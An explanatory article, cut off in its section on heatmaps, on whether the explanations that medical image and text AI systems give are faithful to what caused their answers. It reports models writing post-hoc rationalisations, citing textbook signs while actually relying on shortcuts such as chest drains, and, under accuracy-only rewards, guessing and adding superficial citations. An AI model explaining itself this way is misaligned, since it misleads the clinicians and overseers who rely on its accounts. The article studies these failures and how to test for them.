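# Explanations from medical AI that reads images, text and sound, and whether they are faithful

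## What a medical AI's explanation is and what makes it faithful

Medical AI systems now interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans, recordings of the heart and lungs, and clinical notes, and many also explain their answers. A doctor who asks one whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung may get a "yes", a sentence giving the reason, and a coloured overlay on the image. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be fluent, medically sound and paired with a correct answer, so a reader is unlikely to notice the problem from the text alone.

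### From a scan to a sentence

Most systems that explain images in words are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Audio-language models do the same with sound instead of images. Researchers commonly test vision-language models on medical visual question answering (medical VQA), in which the model answers a written question about a medical image.

In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) built Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans, from nearly a million MRI and CT studies. It has the usual three parts. A visual encoder turns the images into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the images contain. One brain study can run to hundreds of slices across several scans, so the encoder combines information across slices, scans and the whole study. A connector then converts the vectors into the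 form in which a language model represents words. The language model, Qwen3-8B, takes in these vectors together with the question and writes the reply. LLaVA-Med, a smaller open model that researchers in this field often test, has the same three parts, which Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, describe as an image encoder, a lightweight projector and a language model. In an audio-language model, a sound encoder replaces the visual encoder.

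The language model writes its reply one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the image vectors, the question, and whatever the model has already written. Reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes before it, though reasoning written afterward may still accurately describe what influenced the answer.

Neuro-VL's replies first state which scans are available, then give a reasoning trace that links findings to particular scans, and end with the answer. The model learned this format from examples that GPT-5 models wrote from radiologists' reports. Its trace resembles a radiologist's reasoning because it learned to imitate that kind of text. This resemblance does not establish whether the trace also describes how the network arrived at the answer.

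The accuracy of these models depends heavily on the test. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0 (short for Radiology's Last Exam) in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points on its 200 cases, and the best of 16 models scored 758. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero, so someone who is always fully confident and right three times in four would get half the points. On accuracy alone, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, almost matched the radiologists. Ten months earlier, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 83% accuracy for radiologists and 30% for the best model on the first version's 50 cases; Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0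 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, soon measured 51% to 57% for Gemini. Newer results are mixed. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) had physicians grade seven systems on 32 deliberately hard cases, mostly orthopaedic, and only 21% of the 224 answers passed. Neuro-VL beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points across 17 groups of brain-imaging questions. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-6 scored over 85% in almost all settings at judging whether medical images line up, a task on which models a few months older sometimes scored barely above chance. The July ranking is probably already dated, since IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's release of another model on 17 November.

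The explanations that come with the answers take several forms:

- A heatmap is an image overlay meant to show which regions influenced the model's output. The methods that make it are called attribution methods.
- A written rationale is text that gives reasons for an answer. Often the user asks for it once the answer is already there.
- A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer.
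- A region box is a rectangle drawn around the part of the image to which the answer refers.
- A named concept is a clinical term, such as "enlarged heart", that the system scores on the way to its answer or that researchers locate in its internal activity.
- A counterfactual image is a copy of the image with one thing changed, used to see whether the output changes with it.

### Four models and one sentence

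In a hypothetical case, four models receive the same chest X-ray and the question "Is there a pleural effusion?" A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. When the patient is upright, the fluid collects at the bottom and fills the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, which then looks rounded, or "blunted". This patient has an effusion, and the X-ray shows the blunting. All four models answer, "yes, pleural effusion, because the costophrenic angle is blunted".

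The angle model got its "yes" from the blunted angle.

The drain model got its answer from a chest drain, a tube that doctors had placed to let the fluid out. Patients with drains very often have effusions on record, so the tube predicts the label well. But the tube only shows that a doctor found something to drain earlier, and the model was asked whether any fluid is left. A feature that predicts the right answer in the data without being medical evidence for it is called a shortcut.

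The wording model answered "yes" because the question mentioned an effusion, and most such questions in its training data had "yes" as the answer. The film did not affect its answer.

The answer-first model settled on "yes" because of a grey haze over the lower lung, which is respectable evidence of fluid. It then wrote down the textbook sign as its reason. This is post-hoc rationalisation: an explanation composed to fit an answer that the model reached in some other way. (The drain and wording models did this too, with worse evidence behind the answer.)

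All four answers are correct, and all but the wording model's are grounded, meaning that they depend on the supplied image and not only on the question's wording or on general statistics. All four explanations are plausible, meaning that a competent reader would find them convincing, but only the angle model's is faithful.

The wording model is closer to real systems than it may seem. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a text-only model 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that were given the images. Wording can also lead a model to an answer that the scan doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues asked about 320 brain studies that radiologists had reported as normal. GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 87.7% of the time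 when the question was neutral, but only 51.4% of the time when the question assumed an abnormality in a particular location. Neuro-VL, whose training included examples of correcting false premises, stayed above 95% throughout.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Suppose the angle model is given an image of a patient in whom old scar tissue has blunted the costophrenic angle. It wrongly answers "yes, because the angle is blunted". The explanation is still faithful, and it shows the doctor where to look for the mistake.

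### Why a good reader can't settle it

An expert asked to judge the explanations would have to give all four models the same mark, because they wrote the same sentence.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. Judges need an explanation because they don't already understand how the model works, so they can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason. Answer keys written by experts have the same defect, because they record what the model should have used. If the drain model had written "yes, because there is a chest drain", a radiologist would have marked it down, even though the sentence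 would have been true and would have exposed the shortcut.

The grading in *ClinEdge* illustrates how far expert review can go. On its multiple-choice cases, Sharma and colleagues failed any answer that picked the right option based on a wrong reading of the image. This is stricter than counting right options, and it catches many errors. But the physicians were still grading text, so they would have passed the drain model's explanation about the costophrenic angle.

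An explanation can help its users without being even roughly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors because the explanations for wrong answers would look meaningless, but every highlight would still misrepresent what the system used.

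Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of models that supposedly explain themselves by design. For a while, many researchers treated attention, the internal weighting by which a network draws more on some parts of its input than on others, as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to be verified with the same tests as any other explanation. By that standard, Neuro-VL's reasoning trace, which its developers describe as auditable, still has to be tested.

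### Faithfulness as a causal claim

An audit of faithfulness has to change something and observe the effect. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), which uses everyday photographs, states the criterion in causal terms: if an explanation cites a concept as decisive, a minimal change to that concept in the input must produce a predictable change in the output. The change must be predictable because an answer that jumps from "yes" to something irrelevant has changed without supporting the explanation.

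There is a second half to the criterion, which comes from the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg survey. If researchers remove the parts of the input that the explanation treats as unimportant, the answer should stay where it is. So changing what the explanation names should change the answer, and changing what it omits should not. Here is how the four models would answer after three different edits to the film:

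| Model | Source of the original "yes" | Angle redrawn as sharp | Drain erased | Normal film put in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle model | the blunted angle | no | yes | no |
| Drain model | the chest drain | yes | no | no |
| Wording model | the question | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer-first model | haze over the lower lung | yes | yes | no |

Only the angle model behaves as its sentence implies. Swapping in a normal film identifies the wording model, but it can't distinguish between the other three because they all depend on the image in some way. A test of grounding is therefore weaker than a test of faithfulness.

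The same idea has a numerical form. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives to "yes" on film *x*, *r* for the part of the film that the explanation names, and *x* − *r* for the film with that part neutralised. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the probability of the model's answer falls sharply without the part the explanation names, and sufficiency near zero, because that part alone keeps the probability about the same. If the angle model's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.10 when the angle is made sharp, comprehensiveness is 0.85. If the drain model's probability drops only from 0.95 to 0.94, comprehensiveness is 0.01, which shows that its explanation cited an angle the model barely used.

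Redundancy is probably the biggest difficulty in applying the definition. Suppose a fifth model uses both the blunted angle and the haze, and either is enough for a "yes". Sharpening the angle leaves its answer unchanged, so its explanation fails the test, even though the model did use the angle. Heatmaps and erasure tests usually assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and say they don't necessarily endorse it. A partial remedy is to edit the candidate features together as well as one by one.

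The edit can also change the answer just by making the image unlike those the model was trained on. A black patch over the lower lung hides the angle, but the training images may never have included such a patch. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compare a patch over the region that radiologists marked with a patch of equal size elsewhere on the film.

A short explanation doesn't mention that the film was properly exposed or that it showed a chest, though changing either would change the answer. If applied strictly, the rule about omissions would make every short explanation unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg accept something close to this conclusion, because an explanation approximates a much larger process, so it loses information and is bound to diverge from that process for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness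 instead, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs.

That seems right for medicine, where a real model is unlikely to be one of the four pure types. It might rely on the drain when there is one and on the angle otherwise. Its sentence about the angle would then be faithful for newly admitted patients but not for those already being treated, and a single average over both groups would hide this. The choice of test images matters for the same reason. If nearly every effusion in a hospital archive comes with a drain, the archive can't be used to tell the angle model from the drain model, however many films it holds.

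### Two links that need separate tests

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning may influence the answer. There are then two links to examine, from the patient's data to the explanation and from the explanation to the answer.

To test the link from data to explanation, researchers change the image or recording and see whether the explanation changes. To test the link from explanation to answer, they keep the input the same, edit the reasoning text, and see whether the answer follows the edit. Bhowal and Mahanta ask whether the reasoning drove the prediction or decorated a decision already made. Mediation means that the input influences the answer through the written reasoning, and it requires both links.

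Either link can exist without the other. Suppose the models now write "The costophrenic angle is blunted. Answer: yes." The wording model might write the first sentence for any film, because the question mentioned an effusion, and then derive its answer from that sentence. If someone changes "blunted" to "sharp", it answers "no". Its answer depends on an explanation that has nothing to do with the patient. The drain model might do the reverse, describing the angle accurately in each film but basing its answer on the tube.

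LLaVA-Med may show a pattern similar to the wording model's. In the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, it answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image, whereas Bhowal and Mahanta found that its answer followed an edit to its reasoning in 73.5% of eligible cases. The two teams used different questions and prompts, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

If editing an explanation doesn't change the model's answer, that doesn't prove the explanation was false. The angle model could take the state of the angle directly from the image vectors when it writes "yes", and its sentence could still be an accurate report. Editing the sentence would then leave the answer unchanged, which would show only that the model didn't use the text to reach its answer. An edit that does change the answer is ambiguous too, because some models change their answers to match almost any text they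 are given.

Researchers can also add a hint to the input that suggests an answer, often a wrong one, and check whether the model follows the hint and says so. If the model switches to the hinted answer but cites only the costophrenic angle in its explanation, the explanation has left out a known influence on the answer.

Faithfulness can also be divided by where the information behind an answer is held. Contextual faithfulness means that the output follows what is stated in the context window, the text available to the model as it writes, including its own reasoning so far. Parametric faithfulness means that the output depends on the information that the explanation expresses and that is stored in the weights, the numbers fixed during training. For example, "the angle is blunted" is a statement in the context, while "a blunted angle means fluid" is knowledge in the weights. A contextual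 test edits the statement, whereas a parametric test, which Bhowal and Mahanta credit to Tutek and colleagues, alters the weights so that the model unlearns what a reasoning step expresses, and then checks the answer again.

The two tests can give different results for the same explanation. An angle model that doesn't use its own sentence to reach its answer would fail the contextual test, because editing the sentence wouldn't change the answer. It would pass the parametric test, because its "yes" would disappear once it had unlearned the connection between blunting and fluid. The wording model could pass both tests without using the image if it derives its answer from its own invented sentence, so neither test can replace changing the image.

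Both also need more access than a commercial chat window provides. Bhowal and Mahanta needed models with open weights so that they could place edited reasoning in a model's context as if the model had just written it. Their results therefore come from LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, Google's open medical model, not from the top-ranked systems on RadLE 2.0.

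## Training models to write out their reasoning

Models usually learn to explain their answers by imitating examples. Developers of medical systems first took these examples from existing radiology reports, then from larger AI models, and later from doctors recruited to write them. More recently, some developers have dropped the examples and rewarded models for correct answers. These choices affect how good the explanations look, and some also determine whether the explanation could have influenced the answer.

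### Explanations from radiology reports

Radiologists often justify a diagnosis as they write it down. A report might say that a new consolidation, an area of lung where something has replaced the air, is "compatible with" pneumonia. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, collected such sentences from a public archive of 227,827 chest X-ray reports. They searched for phrases like this one, ran a program that recognises 14 kinds of finding, and wrote 12 rules for deciding which finding was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, pairs 38,003 explanations with X-rays. One of the team checked 100 explanations and judged 92 correct. However, *WeNLEX* (2026), which uses the same dataset, notes that about 15% of the explanations have no evidence label, either because the sentence mentions no evidence or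 because the program doesn't recognise it.

The models that Kayser and colleagues trained on this data had two parts. A classifier marked each of ten conditions as negative, uncertain or positive. A text generator then took the classifier's image features, its predictions and the name of one condition, and wrote a sentence justifying the prediction for that condition. Kayser and colleagues call these models self-explaining because errors in the generated text also adjust the classifier during training, which makes the shared image features more useful for writing explanations. This may well improve the features, but they could represent both the blunted angle and the chest drain, and the classifier could still base its prediction on the drain while the generator writes about the angle.

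A clinician rated explanations for 50 X-rays on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The radiologists' explanations averaged only 3.20, partly because some referred to earlier scans that the clinician couldn't see. The best model averaged 2.90. An automatic check then tested whether each model's explanation cited the same findings as the radiologist's. The model that the clinician rated lowest scored highest on this check, at 78%, apparently because most of the radiologists' explanations cite "lung opacity" and that model wrote generic sentences about opacity.

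### Answer first or rationale first

*MedThink* (Gai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared different orders of answer and rationale. The researchers added written rationales to three existing medical VQA datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote the rationales after receiving the image, the question and the correct answer, and doctors checked them. The rationales used for training were therefore literally post-hoc rationalisations, even if they were medically sound.

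The team then trained a small model (223 million parameters) in four ways. These are its accuracies on questions with a limited set of answers:

| Training | R-RAD | R-SLAKE | R-Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 79.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Answer, then rationale | 83.5% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Rationale, then answer | 73.9% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| Rationale from one model, answer from a second | 80.5% | 79.1% | 87.2% |

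Writing the answer first beat writing the rationale first on all three datasets, and it also beat training on answers alone. The rationale came after the answer and so could not have helped produce it. The gain must have come from training, where the extra text presumably taught the model something about the images or the questions. Higher accuracy after training on explanations is therefore weak evidence that a model uses them when it answers.

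The difference in order is easy to write down. For an image *I*, a question *Q*, an answer *A* and a rationale *R*, an answer-first model computes

*P*(*A* | *I*, *Q*) × *P*(*R* | *I*, *Q*, *A*)

and a rationale-first model computes

*P*(*R* | *I*, *Q*) × *P*(*A* | *I*, *Q*, *R*).

In the first product, the probability of the answer doesn't contain *R*, so editing the rationale can't change the answer. In the second it contains *R*, which makes mediation possible, but it also contains *I* and *Q*. The model can therefore take the answer directly from the image or the wording of the question and ignore the rationale. It will write the same kind of text whether or not it uses the rationale. Using a second model for the answer doesn't prevent this, since in MedThink that model also received the image and the question.

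Some evidence suggests that models could reach an answer without relying on the rationale they write. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict multiple-choice answers from the internal activity of vision-language models, before the models generated any text. The classifier did substantially better than the same models did when asked for their answers. Information about the answer is therefore present before the models write any reasoning, though the study doesn't show that they use it when they write their reasoning out.

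The drop in accuracy in the rationale-first row suggests that the rationale had a harmful effect there. If the model had not used the rationale at all, writing it first would probably have reduced accuracy less.

### Ten questions after the answer

Some systems make no attempt to put the reasoning first. MediaEval Medico 2025 was a public challenge in which teams built systems to answer questions about endoscopy images of the digestive tract and to explain the answers. Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed nine of the systems. The one with the best explanation scores, from a group called Team Nepal, worked in three steps:

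1. The vision-language model receives an image and a question, such as whether esophagitis (inflammation of the gullet) is visible. It answers that mild esophagitis is present.
2. The same model answers up to ten further questions about the image, such as where the finding is and what colour it has.
3. A language model summarises the replies in a paragraph, which in the published example opens by declaring that the model is confident.

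The answer is final at the end of step 1, so no part of the explanation can have caused it. The replies are new readings of the image, made for new questions, not a record of step 1, and the summariser has no access to the computation behind any of them. The explanation is therefore post hoc by design, and extra training would not change that.

The explanation may still be accurate. The same weights process the same image in steps 1 and 2, so the redness that produced the "yes" could also produce the reply about colour, but the pipeline cannot check whether it did. The pipeline does provide specific claims that a doctor can compare with the image, and a rough test of consistency. If a model reports a polyp and then gives the number of polyps as zero, at least one reply is wrong. The raw replies are probably more useful than the summary for finding such contradictions, because a fluent paragraph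 can hide them.

Team Nepal's explanations scored 0.90 out of 1 for clarity and 0.74 for what the challenge called faithfulness. A language model assigned both scores by grading the text against a rubric, so the second score is closer to a measure of plausibility, and it may not measure even that reliably. Gautam and colleagues report that answers about whether a finding was present averaged 0.929 in the answering task, while the same type of question averaged 0.099 for correctness in the explanation task. The same model judged both tasks. Different teams took part in each, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

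### How S-Chain teaches reasoning in stages

The most thorough attempt to supply good reasoning for imitation is probably S-Chain, a dataset of brain MRI images for grading dementia. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, wanted reasoning that refers to particular places in the image, and they wanted doctors to write it. They took scans from OASIS, a public Alzheimer's collection, and had three doctors choose the most informative slices. For each slice, the training example has four stages:

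- Q1, location: rectangles around the relevant regions, written as coordinates.
- Q2, description: a short note on what is visible there, such as shrinkage of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory.
- Q3, grade: a score on one of the standard scales that radiologists use for loss of brain tissue.
- Q4, diagnosis: no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

The team kept an annotation only if at least two of the three doctors agreed on it. The dataset has about 12,000 images and over 700,000 question-answer pairs, including translations into 15 more languages. Le-Duc and colleagues estimate that the work took 2,100 hours, most of it spent on translation.

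Those 12,000 images come from only 64 patients, and the 1,542 test images from nine. An average test patient contributes about 170 images, or 11% of the test set, so one patient with an unusual brain could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

The training itself is ordinary imitation. The model receives the image and the final question and has to write the four stages in order. At each position, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the image, the question and the doctors' text up to that point. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

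*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *I*, *Q*4, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the doctors' token at position *t*. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to what the doctors wrote. It contains no term for whether the diagnosis depends on the description, or for whether the description depends on the region in the box. A model that learned each stage separately from the image could also reach a low loss.

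All five models for which the team reports the full comparison were more accurate after training on the four stages than after training on diagnoses alone. The gain ranged from 2.9 percentage points for InternVL2.5, a general-purpose model, to 13.5 for MedGemma. Medical models were also four to five points more accurate when trained on the doctors' reasoning than when trained on reasoning by GPT-4.1, which had received the correct diagnosis and produced its own boxes and notes.

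Every model was weak at drawing the boxes. A standard measure of agreement between two boxes divides the area they share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 100%. ExGra-Med, the medical model that the team studied most closely, averaged 25.3% against the doctors' boxes. After training on GPT-4.1's examples, it averaged 4.3%, so its boxes overlapped very little with the doctors'. Those examples still improved the model's accuracy, so at least part of the benefit of staged reasoning doesn't depend on locating the right area.

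### Supplying and withholding the stages

Le-Duc and colleagues then tested what each stage contributes to ExGra-Med's diagnosis. In some experiments they changed the training examples. In others they trained the model normally but gave it the doctors' text for some stages at test time, so it had to write only the rest.

| Stages in training | Supplied at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | nothing | 49.4% |
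| Description, grade, diagnosis | nothing | 44.4% |
| All four, with boxes from other images | nothing | 55.4% |
| All four | nothing | 60.4% |
| All four | correct boxes, as text | about 62% |
| All four | correct boxes and descriptions | 99% |

For comparison, answering "no dementia" every time would score 36%.

The main result is that the model's diagnostic accuracy rises from 62% to 99% when it has the doctor's description of the slice. This tests the link from explanation to answer and shows that it can be very strong, since different text leads to a different diagnosis on the same scan. It also shows that most of the model's errors come from the description, which it usually gets wrong when it writes its own.

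The result is weaker evidence about the model's normal behaviour. The doctors' notes use a limited vocabulary, and a program that never saw the scan could perhaps learn which phrases go with which diagnosis. Le-Duc and colleagues don't report what happens when the scan changes but the description stays the same, so the 99% may not depend on the scan. A model that follows an expert's text might also rely on other things when it writes the text itself. Testing this requires editing the model's own reasoning.

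None of these experiments alters the scan and checks whether the description changes, so none tests the link from the patient's data to the explanation. The experiments with boxes come closest, since they test whether one part of the explanation depends on another. That dependence is apparently very weak when the boxes are written as coordinates in the text. The model named the right sort of anatomy but made little use of the coordinates. Accuracy rose to 73% when the team trained and tested the model with the regions marked on the image itself, but in a hospital somebody would have to mark them.

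The two rows with missing or wrong boxes are harder to interpret. Le-Duc and colleagues conclude that accurate boxes play a critical role, and the five-point loss from shuffling them is consistent with this. But training with boxes from the wrong images gave results eleven points better than training with no boxes, and accurate location can't explain that difference. The shuffled boxes may not be very wrong, because brains look alike and the doctors kept marking the same few regions. The extra tokens may also help for some reason unrelated to location. With nine test patients, the difference could also be due to chance.

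The model trained without boxes also scored five points lower than the model trained on the diagnosis alone. Training on expert descriptions and grades made the model worse when it had to write them without first naming a region.

#### Tying the text to the region

The team also tried to build the missing connection into the training. Inside the model, both the image patches and the words of the reasoning are vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, with 1 for the same direction. Let *c* be the average vector of the description, *s*(in) its average cosine similarity to the image patches inside the doctors' boxes, and *s*(out) its average similarity to the patches outside. The additional loss is

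*L*(region) = max(0, *m* + *s*(out) − *s*(in))

where *m* is a margin that the developers choose. Suppose *m* is 0.2. If the description has a similarity of 0.5 to the marked region and 0.4 to the rest of the image, the loss is 0.1, and training will try to pull the description towards the region or push it away from the rest. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the pressure stops.

A second added loss makes the description vectors of patients with the same diagnosis more alike and those of patients with different diagnoses less alike. With both losses, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, which means the model got about 32 more of the 1,542 images right. Le-Duc and colleagues call the gain modest and leave open which method is best.

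The region loss measures whether vectors are similar, not what the diagnosis depends on, so it can reach zero even if the model takes its diagnosis from elsewhere in the scan. The second loss might even work against faithfulness, because it rewards the model for encoding the diagnosis in its description. A model whose diagnosis was fixed as "mild dementia" from the start could easily achieve a low loss.

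### Rewarding the answer alone

Reinforcement learning avoids the expense of having doctors write example reasoning. The model tries different replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *MedVLM-R1* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a small vision-language model, using 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans and no example explanations.

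For each question, the model writes six replies. A reply earns 1 point for the right format, with reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. It earns up to 1 more point for the right letter. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reply with the other five:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If three replies earn 2 points and three earn 1, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first three have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training raises the probability of the first three replies, including their reasoning, and lowers that of the other three, including theirs. A further penalty stops the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

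Reinforcement learning raised MedVLM-R1's accuracy across MRI, CT and X-ray questions from 55.1% to 78.2%. Ordinary training on the same 600 answers did almost as well on MRI (94.0% against MedVLM-R1's 95.3%) but scored only 34.0% on X-rays, where MedVLM-R1 scored 69.0%. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning generalises better. However, part of the gap arose because ordinary training lowered the model's X-ray score from 53.0%. The comparison also can't show that the written reasoning helped, because no version received the same rewards and answered directly.

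The scoring program never evaluates the content of the reasoning. If the angle, drain and answer-first models from the earlier example wrote their sentence about the costophrenic angle in the right format, all three would earn the full 2 points, and training would not favour the faithful one. Pan and colleagues found a reply in which the model wrote only that it would now analyse the spine MRI, then gave the correct letter. In other replies, the reasoning pointed to a different option from the one the model chose. They ask whether the model sometimes fits an explanation to an answer it has already predicted. *Med-R1* (2025), which applied the same method to eight types of medical image, concluded that the presence of reasoning matters less than its quality and its fit to the medical domain.

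Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect directly, though in small text-only models on puzzles and other non-medical tasks. After training with rewards for correct answers, the answers depended less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. In 18 tasks, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference by the end of training. On tasks of that kind, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Two remedies worked: a small amount of training to imitate good reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and an extra reward for answers that depend on the reasoning. The extra reward kept the accuracy gains, which suggests that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get reasoning that affects the answer, though so far this has been shown only in these small models.

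A medical successor, *MedAgent-R1* (2026), gives the reward for a correct answer only if the reply passes what the paper calls a faithfulness check. It argues that a plain accuracy reward favours guessing from memory and adding a superficial citation, since this is easier than working through the evidence. The check appears to test whether retrieved evidence supports what the model writes. This should reduce invented claims, but a model could still guess the answer, find a passage that supports it, and receive the full reward.

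### When reasoning makes the answers worse

Users can also ask a model to reason step by step without training it further. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking for a single word or phrase, using seven models and five medical VQA datasets. The direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Reasoning lowered average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for Grok-4-Fast, the smallest drop, and by 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model, the largest. The paper also tested one general-purpose model on non-medical datasets, where reasoning helped.

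Their explanation is that medical images are hard to put into words. A model that answers directly works from the image vectors, while one that reasons first writes a description, then relies more on that description and less on the image with each later step. If the description misses a faint lesion, the later steps build on an incomplete description.

Two experiments support this account. When Wu and colleagues blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with reasoning than without it. It also fell further with reasoning when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Direct answering kept a fair share of its accuracy without an image, which they call "pseudo-robustness" because the model must have been relying on the question's wording. So direct answering, though more accurate, may rely less on the image.

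They then tried two remedies that need no retraining. One adds the coordinates of the relevant region to the question. The other adds a description of the image by a stronger model. On SLAKE, the dataset that comes with boxes, the two together had these effects:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct, with both aids | Reasoning, with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
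| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

Reasoning leads by at most 0.2 points for the first three models, which is closer to a tie than to the reversal Wu and colleagues describe. The aids clearly help reasoning more than they help direct answers, as the perception account predicts. But a good description may also contain the answer, which would leave the model less to perceive and less to reason about. Hulu-Med fits the perception account less well. Even with both aids, it remains more than ten points worse with reasoning than with direct answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that its direct answers draw on language patterns from its medical training. Familiarity with short answers could also contribute.

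The loss of accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness, because reasoning that had no effect on the answer shouldn't make it worse. False boxes and descriptions also lowered accuracy severely, so the written text apparently affects the answers in these models. But the two requests differ in the form of answer required, so the loss can't all be attributed to the reasoning.

#### Cases with several images

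Real diagnosis usually involves more than one image. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedThinkVQA, a benchmark with 720 test cases from a European collection of radiology teaching cases, with about eight images each. The model reads a short clinical history and picks one of five diagnoses. Yao and colleagues removed questions that a set of text-only models could all answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models they tested, at 57.2%.

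Models with a "thinking" mode usually gained five to seven points from it here, and GPT-5.2 rose from 49.9% to 54.9%. The settings differ from those of Wu and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with these. Models with a thinking mode have been trained to reason at length, whereas Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt. The task here, choosing between five diagnoses, also requires more reasoning than their short questions about single images. The benefit also depended on how well the model read images. GPT-5 gained more from thinking as it received more of the images in a case, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model mostly repeated its own misreadings and could score well below its result without reasoning.

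Yao and colleagues divided the reasoning into three steps to find out where it fails: findings for each image, a summary of the whole case, and a comparison of the possible diagnoses. They then gave four models the expert's summary, as Le-Duc and colleagues had done with descriptions. Accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 points, which at least roughly doubled it. All four models did worse when they answered from a summary they had written themselves than when they had no summary. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7.0 to 9.5 points, depending on whether it wrote image findings, a summary or both.

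The same final step therefore produces good answers from an expert's text and poor ones from the model's own. The gain from expert summaries is probably inflated, because these are teaching cases with a known diagnosis, and a summary written for teaching is likely to emphasise the findings that reveal it. The losses from the model's own summaries don't have this problem, and they suggest that the weak step is reading the images. A manual check supports this. Two medical experts reviewed 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44, of which 77% involved a missed or misread image and 23% faulty reasoning.

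## Heatmaps on chest X-rays

If medical models go wrong mostly when they read the image, it would help to know which part of it they used, and a heatmap is supposed to show this. But heatmap methods measure different things, some of which have little to do with what caused the answer. Heatmaps still look more like measurements than a written rationale does, because most come from calculations on the network itself, not from text it has learned to write.

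### Four ways to make a heatmap

Gradient methods use calculus. A gradient is the rate at which the score for an answer would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, the best known of these methods, starts from the network's feature maps. Each one is a coarse grid that records how strongly a learned pattern, say a rounded corner, appears at each position on the film. Grad-CAM gives every pattern a weight and adds up the weighted grids:

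*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

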